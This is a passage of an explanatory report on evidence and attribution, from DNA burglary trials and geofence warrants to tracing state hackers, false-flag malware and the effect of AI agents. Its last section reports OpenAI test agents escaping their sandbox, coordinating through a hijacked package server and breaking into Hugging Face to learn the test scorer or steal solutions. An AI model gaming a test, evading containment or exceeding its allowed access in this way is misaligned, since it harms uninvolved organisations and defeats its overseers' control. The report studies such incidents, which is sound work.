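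By contrast, *Effect of forensic evidence on criminal justice case processing* (Peterson, Hickman and colleagues, 2013), a larger analysis, found that arrests were more likely where police had collected evidence, and that charges and convictions were more likely where a laboratory had examined it. The analysis covered 4,205 cases of several kinds from five jurisdictions.

The two results may be compatible. Police collect evidence at almost every murder scene, so its presence can't do much to distinguish solved murders from unsolved ones, whereas its presence varies a great deal among burglaries. But neither study can establish whether the evidence led to arrests and convictions. Police search harder in cases they think they can solve, and a laboratory has more reason to examine a sample once there is a suspect to compare it with. Both practices would make evidence more common in cases that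 end in arrest or conviction, even if the evidence didn't produce those outcomes.

### The DNA Field Experiment

A randomised trial avoids this problem, and *The DNA field experiment* (Roman, Reid and colleagues, 2009) reports one on property crime. After an ordinary American burglary, a patrol officer interviews the victim, may look for fingerprints or witnesses, and leaves quickly, because burglary is a low priority. Detectives told the researchers they unofficially closed such cases after about 15 days if they had no suspect.

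The trial took place in Denver, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Topeka and Orange County, California. Between 2005 and 2007, police there collected biological material at 2,160 crime scenes, most of them burglaries. The material included blood, saliva and swabs from objects the offender had probably touched. The researchers randomly chose 1,079 cases in which a laboratory would test the material and search the DNA databases. In the other 1,081, the laboratory did no testing for at least 60 days and detectives worked as usual. The researchers did not tell the police which cases were in which group.

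| Outcome | DNA tested | DNA not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect identified | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| Suspect arrested | 21.9% | 10.1% |
| Prosecutor accepted the case | 19.3% | 8.1% |

DNA testing more than doubled every outcome. Traditional methods, including fingerprints, identified a suspect in about 12% of cases in both groups, so without DNA, detectives would have missed nearly all the suspects it identified. Each additional arrest cost just over $14,000 on average, and less than $4,000 in the cheapest places. When investigators had both DNA and fingerprints, the DNA database identified a suspect in 16% of cases and the fingerprint database in 8%.

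For every 100 cases tested, the laboratory obtained a DNA profile in about 70 and could enter one in the national database in about 55. The database returned a match in 23, which led to a suspect in 19 and an arrest in 14. Some profiles did not qualify for the database because nobody could show that the DNA came from the burglar. This happened often in Orange County, which concentrated on objects the burglar might have touched. Fewer than 3% of tested cases there led to an arrest through a match, compared with more than a third in Denver, which concentrated on blood.

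Identifying a suspect did not always lead to an arrest either. Denver's police arrested 86% of the suspects they identified through the database, and Topeka's arrested 24%. A database match did not justify an arrest warrant in Topeka, so detectives first had to obtain a new sample from the suspect, by consent or with a search warrant, and wait for the laboratory to confirm the match.

The trial covers only crime scenes where police had found biological material. At most burglaries, either the burglar leaves none or police don't look for it. Roman and colleagues report that in England and Wales, after several years of extra government funding, investigators collected DNA at 12% of crime scenes in 2004–05. If testing yields 18 more suspects for every 100 scenes with DNA, as in the American trial, it would yield about two more for every 100 scenes overall. That would help, because police solve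 so few burglaries, but they would need many more suspects to solve most of them.

In the trial, about 42% of the profiles that laboratories entered produced a match. DNA databases have grown since then, and Roman (2026) explains in *Using DNA to Improve Public Safety Through Better Investigations* that the same evidence yields more leads as a database grows, because there are more profiles to compare it with.

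### Detection and deterrence

The trial measured detection, which is how often police identify the person who committed a crime. A database could also deter crime, if the people in it commit fewer later offences because they expect to be caught.

Roman reports that studies in the United States and Denmark, including one by Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), found fewer new convictions among people whose DNA the authorities had collected. The drop was largest soon after collection and appeared strongest among younger people and those with shorter criminal records. Other research links larger databases with lower rates of violent and property crime. Roman does not say how large these effects are.

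Convictions are an imperfect measure of behaviour because they depend on both how many crimes people commit and how often police catch them. If a DNA database only improved detection, the people in it would be convicted more often. A fall in their convictions therefore suggests that they committed fewer crimes, and it probably understates the drop in crime. This reasoning requires a fair comparison, and people whose DNA police collect may differ from people whose DNA they do not. Researchers need groups that are otherwise alike, such as people charged just before and just after a law expanded collection.

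This kind of deterrence also only works on offenders who know about the database, expect to keep the same DNA and want to avoid punishment. Some human offenders meet all three conditions and offend anyway, which may be why the effect appears stronger early in a criminal career.

### What a body supplies besides traces

Police benefit from an offender having a body even if they never call a laboratory. Other people can see and recognise it. It is always in some country, and usually within reach of the police there. It cannot be in two distant places within minutes. It belongs to the same person from one crime to the next, and the authorities can lock it up.

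Whether police identify a suspect depends mostly on whether someone can recognise the offender. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales closed 1.8% of violent crimes involving domestic abuse because they had no suspect, compared with 19.5% of other violent crimes. Victims of domestic abuse nearly always know who the offender is. The Home Office gives a similar reason why police identify suspects much more often in violent and sexual offences than in thefts or vandalism, where the victim may never meet the offender. Police brought charges in 23.2% of shoplifting cases but only 2.8% of other thefts. Shoplifters steal in front of staff and cameras, and staff sometimes detain them on the spot.

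Personal connections are common in American homicides too. In the FBI's figures for 2025, about 52% of homicide victims were killed by a relative or someone else they knew, and about 18% by a stranger. For the remaining 30%, the relationship was mostly unknown. In robberies, only about a quarter of victims knew the robber. The homicide figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because police can record a relationship only if they have some idea who the killer was, and strangers probably commit a larger share of unsolved killings than of solved ones.

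On this evidence, an identity that stays the same is next in importance. It makes the databases useful and lets one crime help to solve another. In one Orange County case, a DNA sample from a burglary solved three more burglaries and a homicide, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2008). In a New York pilot project that Roman and colleagues describe, 37 of 201 burglary samples matched DNA from other unsolved crimes, including sexual assaults and robberies. Denver's prosecutors could obtain an arrest warrant for a DNA profile without a name, which kept the deadline for prosecution from expiring while police looked for the person.

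The limit on how fast people can travel is more useful for ruling them out. It ruled out Lukis Anderson, whose DNA seemed to place him at a murder that happened while he was in hospital.

Custody prevents offending against the public for as long as it lasts, whether or not the prisoner responds to punishment. But only about one in eight detections from the British DNA database led to custody, by the estimates that Roman and colleagues cite. About half led to a conviction, and a quarter of those convictions led to a custodial sentence. Custody may still prevent a lot of crime, because a small number of prolific offenders can commit many burglaries. Roman notes that investigations using DNA tend to identify people with longer criminal histories than conventional investigations do.

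We can't tell from these figures how much enforcement depends on custody or on the offender being within a court's reach, because nearly every suspect in them had a body that local police could, in principle, find and hold. To learn what happens without these advantages, we have to look at offenders beyond reach, such as hackers in countries that will not arrest them.

### Digital records of a person who was there

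Many of the records that place a person at a crime are now digital. Phones report their locations, cameras film streets and shops, automatic readers record number plates, and banks record where customers use their cards. In the Kumra murder case, phone records helped show that the presence of DeAngelo Austin's and Javier Garcia's DNA had no innocent explanation.

Baltimore's police cleared 44% of robberies in 2025, up from 35% the year before. Officials credited better coordination between investigators, using data to decide where to send officers, and closer work with prosecutors. A reader who had met the city's head of criminal investigations commented on Asher's article and also credited data from cameras, number-plate readers and phones. Because so many things changed at once, the rise is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

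Police usually begin with a suspect and ask where that person was. With a geofence warrant, they instead give a company a place and a time and ask which phones were there, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*.

The leading case began on 20 May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage established that the robber had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. In June they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History, a service that recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) sets out the three steps:

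1. Google supplied anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
2. Police narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of anonymous data for the remaining phones, including where they had gone outside the circle.
3. Police narrowed the list again, and Google gave them the users' names and phone numbers.

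Police ended up with three names, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and gone towards a residential area straight afterwards. By itself this was a lead, since a customer could have made much the same journey. The lead became more persuasive because witnesses had described a robber with a phone, and police investigated further before a grand jury charged him.

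Chatrie argued that the search had violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The trial judge agreed that the warrant was unconstitutional but allowed the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the appeals court then held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data. The full appeals court split evenly on that question.

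On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that there had been a search. Eight years earlier, in *Carpenter v. United States*, it had reached the same conclusion about phone companies' records of which mast a phone connects to. Those records located a phone only to within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Google's data located it to within about 20 metres, about 720 times a day, and could suggest which floor of a building it was on.

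The government replied that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that the Fourth Amendment does not depend on how much information police take and that using an ordinary phone service is not sharing one's movements in the normal sense. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority, and Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

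The ruling does not ban geofence warrants. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Google began moving location histories onto users' own devices in 2023 and later stopped answering geofence warrants, according to the privacy site I Am Not the Product. Other companies, including Microsoft, Uber and Snap, still keep location data on their servers.

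Unlike DNA, a phone can be left at home or lent to someone, so its records may not show where its owner was. Garcia's lawyer, for example, said that a cousin had borrowed Garcia's phone. Investigators therefore look for a camera image, a witness or other evidence of who had the phone at the time. Phone records can also bring innocent people who were nearby under investigation, just as a fingerprint on a shop door may belong to a passer-by.

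The strength of a record thus depends more on whether investigators can tie it to a person's body than on whether it is digital. They can often tie a phone's movements to its owner, because most people carry their own phones. A shoemark is physical, but without a suspect it may fit thousands of people. When an intruder logs in to a company's server with a stolen password, the log may record the exact second and the address of the connecting machine, but the intruder may not have been near either computer.

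## How are computer intrusions traced to people, and how strong is the evidence?

Investigators usually start with the victim's records, then look for the machines that contacted the victim, the accounts behind those machines, and finally the people who used the accounts. Few traces identify a person on their own, so investigators normally have to combine many weak ones, at least some of which must be hard to fake.

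### What each kind of evidence can identify

An IP address leads to a machine. Rid and Buchanan explain in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that what investigators can learn next depends on how the intruder gained control of it. If the intruder rented a server, the hosting company may have a name, a payment record and a list of logins, though the name may be false. If the intruder hijacked someone else's computer, the owner may know nothing about it, like Karen in Lin's example. If the intruder owns the server, it can lead investigators to a physical location. Intruders also tend to reuse servers because setting up new ones takes time and money, so the same address in two victims' records suggests that one group attacked both.

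Malicious software, or malware, can link intrusions in a similar way. An analyst can compute a file's hash, a short string of characters that changes whenever the file does, and use it to find exact copies on other machines. Since intruders often alter their software, analysts also look for distinctive code that two programs share. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared important modules with a spying program called Duqu. That code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both programs. Many modules are so common that finding one in two programs is only weak evidence of a shared author. Even rare code points only to whoever wrote it or had access to its source code, and someone else may have used it in the intrusion.

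Working habits can suggest a region or an organisation. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had linked to APT1. The officers ran their control system during Shanghai business hours and switched it off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Language can help too. The programmers who wrote the spying program Careto used Spanish slang in their file names and had set their computers to Spanish. But Rid and Buchanan regard both kinds of clue as easy to fake.

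Online personas bring investigators closer to identifying a person. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed that somebody called "cpyy" was involved in a series of intrusions, and registration records linked that name to a man called Chen Ping. A folder called "office" in Chen's public photo album contained pictures of military hats, equipment and a building. The researcher matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of another Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because it combines several sources, although they note that some leading security companies are sceptical of research into personas.

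Email and social media companies have records that outsiders cannot see. These may include an account's creation date, the IP addresses and devices used to log in, saved contacts, and a recovery email address. Payment records can add a name, such as that of the person who collects the money. Investigators can sometimes use these records to connect an alias to a real person, but they still have to establish who was using the account at the time of the intrusion.

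Intruders also make mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, a website for selling illegal drugs, advertised it under a username that he also used in a request for technical help, which included an email address containing his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leading member of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on the software that hid his IP address before joining a chat that the FBI was watching. According to Rid and Buchanan, the most convincing published evidence generally comes from errors like these.

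Evidence about who ordered an intrusion usually has to come from outside the computers. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted a phone call or recruited someone inside the suspected organisation. When foreign spies broke into American military and research computers in the late 1990s, investigators checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. These wider sources let them attribute the campaign, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Agencies are often reluctant to publish such evidence because it could expose their sources, so outsiders may have to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

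### How analysts combine the evidence

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what the software did. Operational analysts combine these findings with other information, such as the skills the intrusion required and the political situation, and develop competing explanations. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. The conclusions usually become less certain with each layer, because logs and code can show how an intruder entered a network but rarely why.

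Analysts do not always work in that order. They may look for an unnoticed intrusion because of a political crisis, or return to the logs with a new theory. This is useful, but it can lead to the kind of error the FBI made with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint, when examiners who expected a match began to find one. Rid and Buchanan describe a hypothetical case in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without evidence of a link, that Iran directed them. They recommend that senior officials look for weak assumptions and, when the stakes are high, have a separate team repeat the whole analysis.

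Analysts generally state their confidence in words such as "likely" or "high confidence". Rid and Buchanan defend this practice and doubt that anyone can reduce attribution to a calculation, but they give no error rate for attribution. Unlike the researchers who tested fingerprint examiners, analysts may never learn the right answer, because the accused government denies involvement and no one confesses. An analyst's "high confidence" therefore lacks the kind of track record that fingerprint identification now has.

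Publishing the evidence partly makes up for this, because other people can check it. Several companies and research institutes examined Stuxnet's code, and each added to the analysis. By contrast, when US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta discussed a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, he only hinted that Iran was responsible and gave no evidence that anyone could test.

### The case against Park Jin Hyok

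One of the most detailed public attributions is *Criminal Complaint* (2018), in which FBI agent Nathan Shields accused Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, of belonging to a conspiracy behind three attacks. In November 2014, intruders stole films and confidential data from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. Sony had made *The Interview*, a comedy about North Korea's leader. In February 2016, intruders used fraudulent transfers to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment to release them.

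The FBI examined the victims' computers and used about 100 search warrants to obtain the records of roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. It also sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

Much of the evidence centres on an email account called tty198410. Its users had connected it to several other accounts, which they used against both Sony and banks in Bangladesh:

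| Account | Connection to tty198410 | Use against Sony | Use against banks in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Andoson David" (Facebook) | Registered with tty198410 | Posted links to malware on actors' pages | None described |
| watsonhenny (email) | Same device; gave tty198410 as its recovery address | Signed up for a Sony file-sharing service | Stored 37 addresses of central bank staff |
| yardgen (email) | Same device and same IP address on one day | Researched an actor's email address | Sent fake job applications to central bank staff |
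| mrwangchung01 (email) | Same device | None described | Received a test of the emails later sent to other banks |

One exchange suggests that the users of these accounts worked closely together. On 6 September 2014, tty198410 received a security alert from Facebook. Six hours later, yardgen sent tty198410 an almost identical message, but it was addressed to an actor in *The Interview* and contained a different link. The same device had accessed both accounts that day. Shields inferred that someone had turned the real alert into a phishing message for the actor and was testing it.

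Separate confirmation came from the bank's own computers, at least three of which had tried to download the file linked in yardgen's job applications. Two belonged to people who had received the emails, and the third belonged to someone in watsonhenny's address book. One intruder also tried to log in to the bank's payment system using the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account there. The same group was already targeting the exchange, so Shields concluded that an intruder running several break-ins at once had mixed them up.

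The malware also linked several of the intrusions. The programs used the same method to erase files and the same table of data to disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted web browsing. Shields argued that so many similarities together pointed to a group with access to the same library of source code, though he accepted that any one of them might mean only that somebody had shared or sold the code.

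The link to WannaCry relies more on malware than the others do. WannaCry's earliest version shared code with a program that the group used against banks. A program that spread the next version took instructions through a computer in Saudi Arabia. The group had broken into that computer by 2015 and used it to create an account that sent malicious emails to banks in Bangladesh. In the weeks before the outbreak, someone at a North Korean IP address also repeatedly visited a blog about the software flaw that WannaCry exploited. This clue is weak on its own, because many security researchers must have been reading the same blog.

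Logins from North Korean addresses helped to identify the country. North Korea had only 1,024 addresses assigned directly to it, and most of its citizens could not use the global internet, whereas an address in a large country may belong to almost anyone, or to a hijacked computer. The North Koreans who could use it expected the authorities to watch them. Shields concluded that the government had probably approved the activity. The threatening image that appeared on Sony's computers was saved in North Korea's time zone, but this was a much weaker clue because South Korea and Japan used the same one.

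### From an alias to a man

The people who used tty198410 often called themselves Kim Hyon Woo, which Shields believed was an alias. To link the alias to Park, the FBI looked at a second set of accounts, used by programmers at a North Korean front company called Chosun Expo. Park worked for the company in Dalian, in north-eastern China, where its programmers did ordinary software jobs for clients. In January 2011, one of Park's managers emailed a client a résumé with Park's photograph, date of birth and university.

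Park used several of the Chosun Expo accounts under his own name, and one of them, ttykim1018, was closely connected to tty198410. Each account had the other in its address book. tty198410 stored a password-protected file online that only one other account, ttykim1018, could access. Someone had used each account to register with a video service, giving the same distinctive biographical detail both times. That detail also appeared in records of payment accounts linked to ttykim1018 and to another of Park's accounts.

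The login locations for the Chosun Expo accounts also seemed to change when Park moved. People logged in from Dalian between 2011 and 2013, and from North Korea from 2014 onwards. Emails between the company and its client indicate that Park's posting in Dalian ended between September 2013 and February 2014. Comparing logins with a person's recorded travel in this way can help link an alias to that person.

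The evidence that one group carried out the Sony and Bangladesh Bank attacks is strong, because records from email providers agree with records from the victims. The evidence that Park had access to the group's accounts is also good, but several people shared them. A man claiming to be a former North Korean diplomat used the watsonhenny account to discuss shipments of commodities, and another name, with the initials P.K.J., appears throughout the Chosun Expo accounts. Shields therefore claimed only that Park was Kim Hyon Woo or one of the people with access to that persona's accounts. He did not claim that Park wrote WannaCry or typed the commands used to rob the bank.

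Shields also only had to establish probable cause, which is enough for an arrest warrant but much less than a conviction requires. A defence lawyer might have asked who else at Chosun Expo knew the password to the shared file.

### Why the trail often breaks

Park's group usually hid its location by sending traffic through other people's machines. A worm, malware that spreads by itself, broke into computers in many countries and emailed their passwords to accounts the group controlled. The group could then use those computers to attack new victims. At other times it used commercial services that relay traffic for many customers. The victim sees only the last machine in the chain, and investigators need each machine's records to find the one before it, so a single missing record can stop them.

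Records often go missing. As Lin noted, internet providers may keep theirs only briefly, and intruders destroy what they can. One program in the Bangladesh Bank attack ran in the computer's memory and erased itself from the hard drive. The intruders also deleted some of the evidence of their logins. Investigators recovered two important internet domain names partly by luck, because an application had crashed and the computer had saved a copy of its memory.

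Other records are abroad. An investigator who follows a chain of relays through four countries may need help from four governments, and any of them can refuse or reply after the records are gone. The FBI could make about 85 formal requests in Park's case because the attacks were so serious. A small company whose customer data is stolen can't expect the same effort.

New online identities are easy to create. The user of one Facebook account used in the attack on Sony created it as John Mogabe and renamed it WatsonHenny about an hour later. Intruders can abandon every account and server they have used and start again. Investigators can then connect the old identity to the new one only if something carries over, such as a recovery address or a device. Intruders often keep something because replacing everything is inconvenient.

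Shared tools cause the opposite problem by making different groups look alike. Rid and Buchanan cite research by the security company FireEye on suppliers that gave the same software to several hacking groups. Analysts who see that software at two victims may wrongly conclude that one group attacked both. Security companies also use different methods to decide which intrusions belong together, so they may disagree about how large a campaign is.

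### Olympic Destroyer

All these problems can arise without anyone trying to frame someone else. The best-known case of deliberately planted evidence began on 9 February 2018, at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Malware that researchers later named Olympic Destroyer disabled many of the organisers' computers. The stadium's wireless network failed, the Games' website went down, and some spectators could not print their tickets.

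North Korea was an obvious suspect. Part of the malware resembled software used by the Lazarus Group, the name security researchers give to the hackers behind the Sony attack. Other analysts saw similarities to the tools of Chinese groups. The most specific link to Lazarus was a hidden record called a Rich header, which Microsoft's programming tools automatically add to a program and which describes the tools the programmer used. The header in one component of Olympic Destroyer was identical to the one in a known Lazarus program.

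Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the header with the program that contained it. According to the header, the programmer had used a version of Microsoft's tools from the 1990s, but the program had features that only a much later version could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program to make North Korea look responsible. The forgery was plausible because most of the 32-bit malware attributed to North Korea had been built with the same old tools, according to Shields. Anyone with a copy of the malware could repeat Kaspersky's comparison instead of trusting the company.

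The discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the forger. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, in the same indictment that dealt with NotPetya, and alleged that they had imitated Lazarus's malware. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had banned its team from competing under the Russian flag over a doping scandal. Russia denied involvement.

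### What planting does to the odds

As with the keyboard setting in the APT1 case, the chance of planting limits how much a match can prove. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a hacking group's distinctive marks appear in 90% of its own intrusions. The marks are so unusual that another intruder would produce them by chance only once in a million intrusions, but one in 50 other intruders would plant them. The likelihood ratio is:

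LR = 0.9 / (0.02 + 0.000001) ≈ 45

Rarer marks would hardly raise the ratio. If the prior odds that the group was responsible were 1 to 20, a ratio of 45 raises them to 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. An analyst who forgot that the marks might have been planted would calculate a ratio of 900,000 and be almost certain that the group was responsible.

A second mark of the same kind may not strengthen the evidence. Suppose each mark appears in 90% of the group's intrusions and 2% of other people's, a ratio of 45. If the marks appear independently in the group's intrusions, both appear in 81% of them. But if everyone else who plants one mark also plants the other, both still appear in 2% of other people's intrusions. The ratio for the pair is then 0.81 divided by 0.02, or about 40. An analyst who assumed the marks were also independent in other people's intrusions would multiply 45 by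 45 and get 2,025.

Checking whether the marks fit the rest of the evidence is more useful. Suppose a forger leaves an inconsistency like the one in Olympic Destroyer 30% of the time, and the real group leaves one by accident in one intrusion in a thousand. If analysts find such an inconsistency, the odds that the group was responsible fall from 2.25 to 1 to about 1 to 133, so it is almost certainly innocent. If they look and find nothing, the odds rise only to about 3.2 to 1, because 70% of forgeries contain no such inconsistency.

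The prior odds can also be misleading, because analysts tend to suspect whoever has attacked before, and other attackers can take advantage of this. In the Kellogg Insight article *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the economist Sandeep Baliga says that if the United States expects attacks from Russia, then China or even France could attack it and expect Russia to get the blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* presents the formal model behind this argument. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious, so they become more aggressive too. The share of intruders who plant a group's marks may therefore grow as the group becomes more notorious.

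### Can attribution be solved?

Many writers on computer security have treated attribution as a technical problem that the internet's design makes almost impossible to solve. Traffic can pass through any number of machines, and nothing in it proves who sent it. On this view, an investigator who finds a good clue still can't rule out that someone planted it.

The usual reply is that a forger can easily plant one clue but would struggle to keep every independent record consistent with it. To frame Park, a forger would have needed to use North Korean addresses to open accounts as early as 2007, maintain them for years at several companies, match them to a real programmer's posting in China, and get the right traces onto the central bank's computers. A North Korean insider might have managed parts of this, but an outsider copying a header from an old program could not. Records held by different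 companies therefore support an attribution better than many clues in one piece of malware.

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree and that its quality depends on how much a government is willing to spend. Lindsay makes a similar argument in *Tipping the Scales*. Valuable targets give defenders more reason to pay for an investigation, and ambitious attacks give intruders more chances to make a mistake, so attribution should work best for the attacks that matter most, and small ones should remain anonymous. The attacks on Sony and Bangladesh Bank fit this pattern.

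Rid and Buchanan's claim that intruders reliably make mistakes is hard to test because their evidence comes mainly from published investigations, and companies publish their successes. An intruder who made no mistakes, or whose false flag worked, would not appear among the solved cases. Rid and Buchanan accept that attribution takes time, and that a government may have to respond to a crisis before the analysis is finished.

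### How AI changes the evidence

Analysts recognise a hacking group partly by its habits, such as the scripts it reuses, the tools it prefers and the order in which it tries things. Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* argues that AI agents could obscure these habits. If two unrelated groups use the same agent against similar networks, the agent may attack similarly for both, and analysts may mistake them for one group. An agent may also choose different methods for each victim, making one group look like several. Agents can also run at any hour, or only at hours their operator chooses, so the timing of an attack may reveal little about when the operator works.

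This argument is about what could happen, and Conscia does not test it in an experiment. But hackers have already handed much of their work to agents. Conscia describes a 2025 campaign in which, according to Anthropic, hackers probably connected to China used Claude for most stages of intrusions against about 30 organisations. In such an attack, the victims' logs mainly record the agent's choices.

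AI could also make false flags easier to plant. The forger of Olympic Destroyer's header had to obtain a Lazarus program and copy the right part of it. An operator could tell an AI agent to imitate a group's behavior throughout an intrusion, including its choice of tools, naming habits and timing. In the invented example, if one in ten other intruders planted the group's marks instead of one in 50, the likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 9 and the probability from 69% to about 31%. An agent might also make fewer careless errors of the kind that exposed the Olympic forgery, but it would still have no control over records that other companies had already made.

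Conscia suggests that analysts study how an agent behaves, such as how many times it fails before changing its approach, or when it waits for a human's permission. These patterns might reveal how somebody configured the agent, but groups that used the same agent in the same way would produce the same patterns. Conscia expects investigators to rely more on the attacker's goals, as shown by which organisations it targets and what information it takes, because a person or organisation still sets those goals. That reasoning would not apply to a rogue AI pursuing its own goals.

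AI may also help investigators, because language models can compare writing styles across far more text than a human expert could read. Security Boulevard's *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?* (2026) describes tests by the journalist Megan McArdle in which AI models identified the author of an anonymous passage, sometimes from only 124 words. A ransom note could be connected with forum posts this way, for example. The method works only if investigators have other writing by the same person, and an intruder can avoid it by having a language model write the note.

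Language models can also do some of the reading that attribution requires. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that extracts details such as the malware, tools and dates from an analyst's question, then searches a collection of reports on earlier attacks for similar cases. One model checks whether the reports are relevant, and if they are not, the system searches the web. Another model names the most likely group and explains its choice. Rani and Shukla report that the system's answers are highly consistent and its explanations agree with those of experts.

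The system can give consistent answers that are still wrong. If somebody plants a Lazarus mark, it will tend to find reports about Lazarus and may write a persuasive explanation for the wrong answer. Earlier analysts' mistakes in the reports will also mislead it. Like the fingerprint search that led the FBI to Mayfield, the system chooses from names already on file. An AI agent acting for itself would not be on a list of known hacking groups, so the system might name whichever group the agent most resembled.

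## How were the AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 identified?

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by AI agents that were not on any list of hacking groups. It recovered a record of more than 17,000 of their actions but still could not tell whose agents they were. It learned this from OpenAI, which had been running them in a test and had not noticed that they had reached the internet. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had broken into three other organisations.

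### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it puts on its models for customers, in isolated environments with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck often looked for ways to cheat.

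The agents could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network. They began using it to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July some of them exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, those agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems by using passwords and access keys that people had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting flaws in how the company processes datasets.

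The agents were still trying to do well in the test. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Neither account describes any further aim. OpenAI had authorised the agents' aim but not their methods, and it could stop them once it tried, so they do not fully fit the definition of a rogue AI. An AI that did fit it might have left much the same traces at Hugging Face.

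### Two early warnings at OpenAI

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged something scanning the machines on its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents then used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed its tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

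OpenAI could identify the source both times because it owned the machines, ran the models and kept the records. Its staff had more trouble judging how serious the behaviour was. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

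Hugging Face had no such records of the agents. It detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. By then the company had reported the incident to law enforcement.

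Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a model on a provider's servers whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because the agents ran mainly on an unreleased model during a test by that model's developer. As in the Mayfield case, the right answer was not among the candidates, at least not those Hugging Face named publicly. Hugging Face was nearly right in thinking that somebody had built the agents on software for security research.

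### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

The agents had attacked Hugging Face from an intermediate machine, where they had taken control of a security-testing application run by an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine. Its investigators matched these logs with Hugging Face's own to work out which commands had produced which effects.

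The agents had encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, to decipher most of the material. Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

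*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The timeline begins two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems because the logs from the intermediate machine included their preparations.

The record also contained clues about motive. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they asked the service only to simulate it. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. A thief looking for money or trade secrets would probably have opened something else, so this suggested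 an agent trying to pass the test. But any organisation using ExploitGym might have been running that agent.

### Why the record did not name anyone

Nearly every identity in the record belonged to someone who had done nothing wrong. The commands came through a stranger's application on Modal. The agents logged in to Hugging Face with its users' exposed passwords and access keys, and passed instructions through a public dataset there. They also stored files in an account on another platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, using login details they had found in a public archive. An investigator who followed any of these leads would have reached someone like Karen in Lin's example, whose computer George had hijacked.

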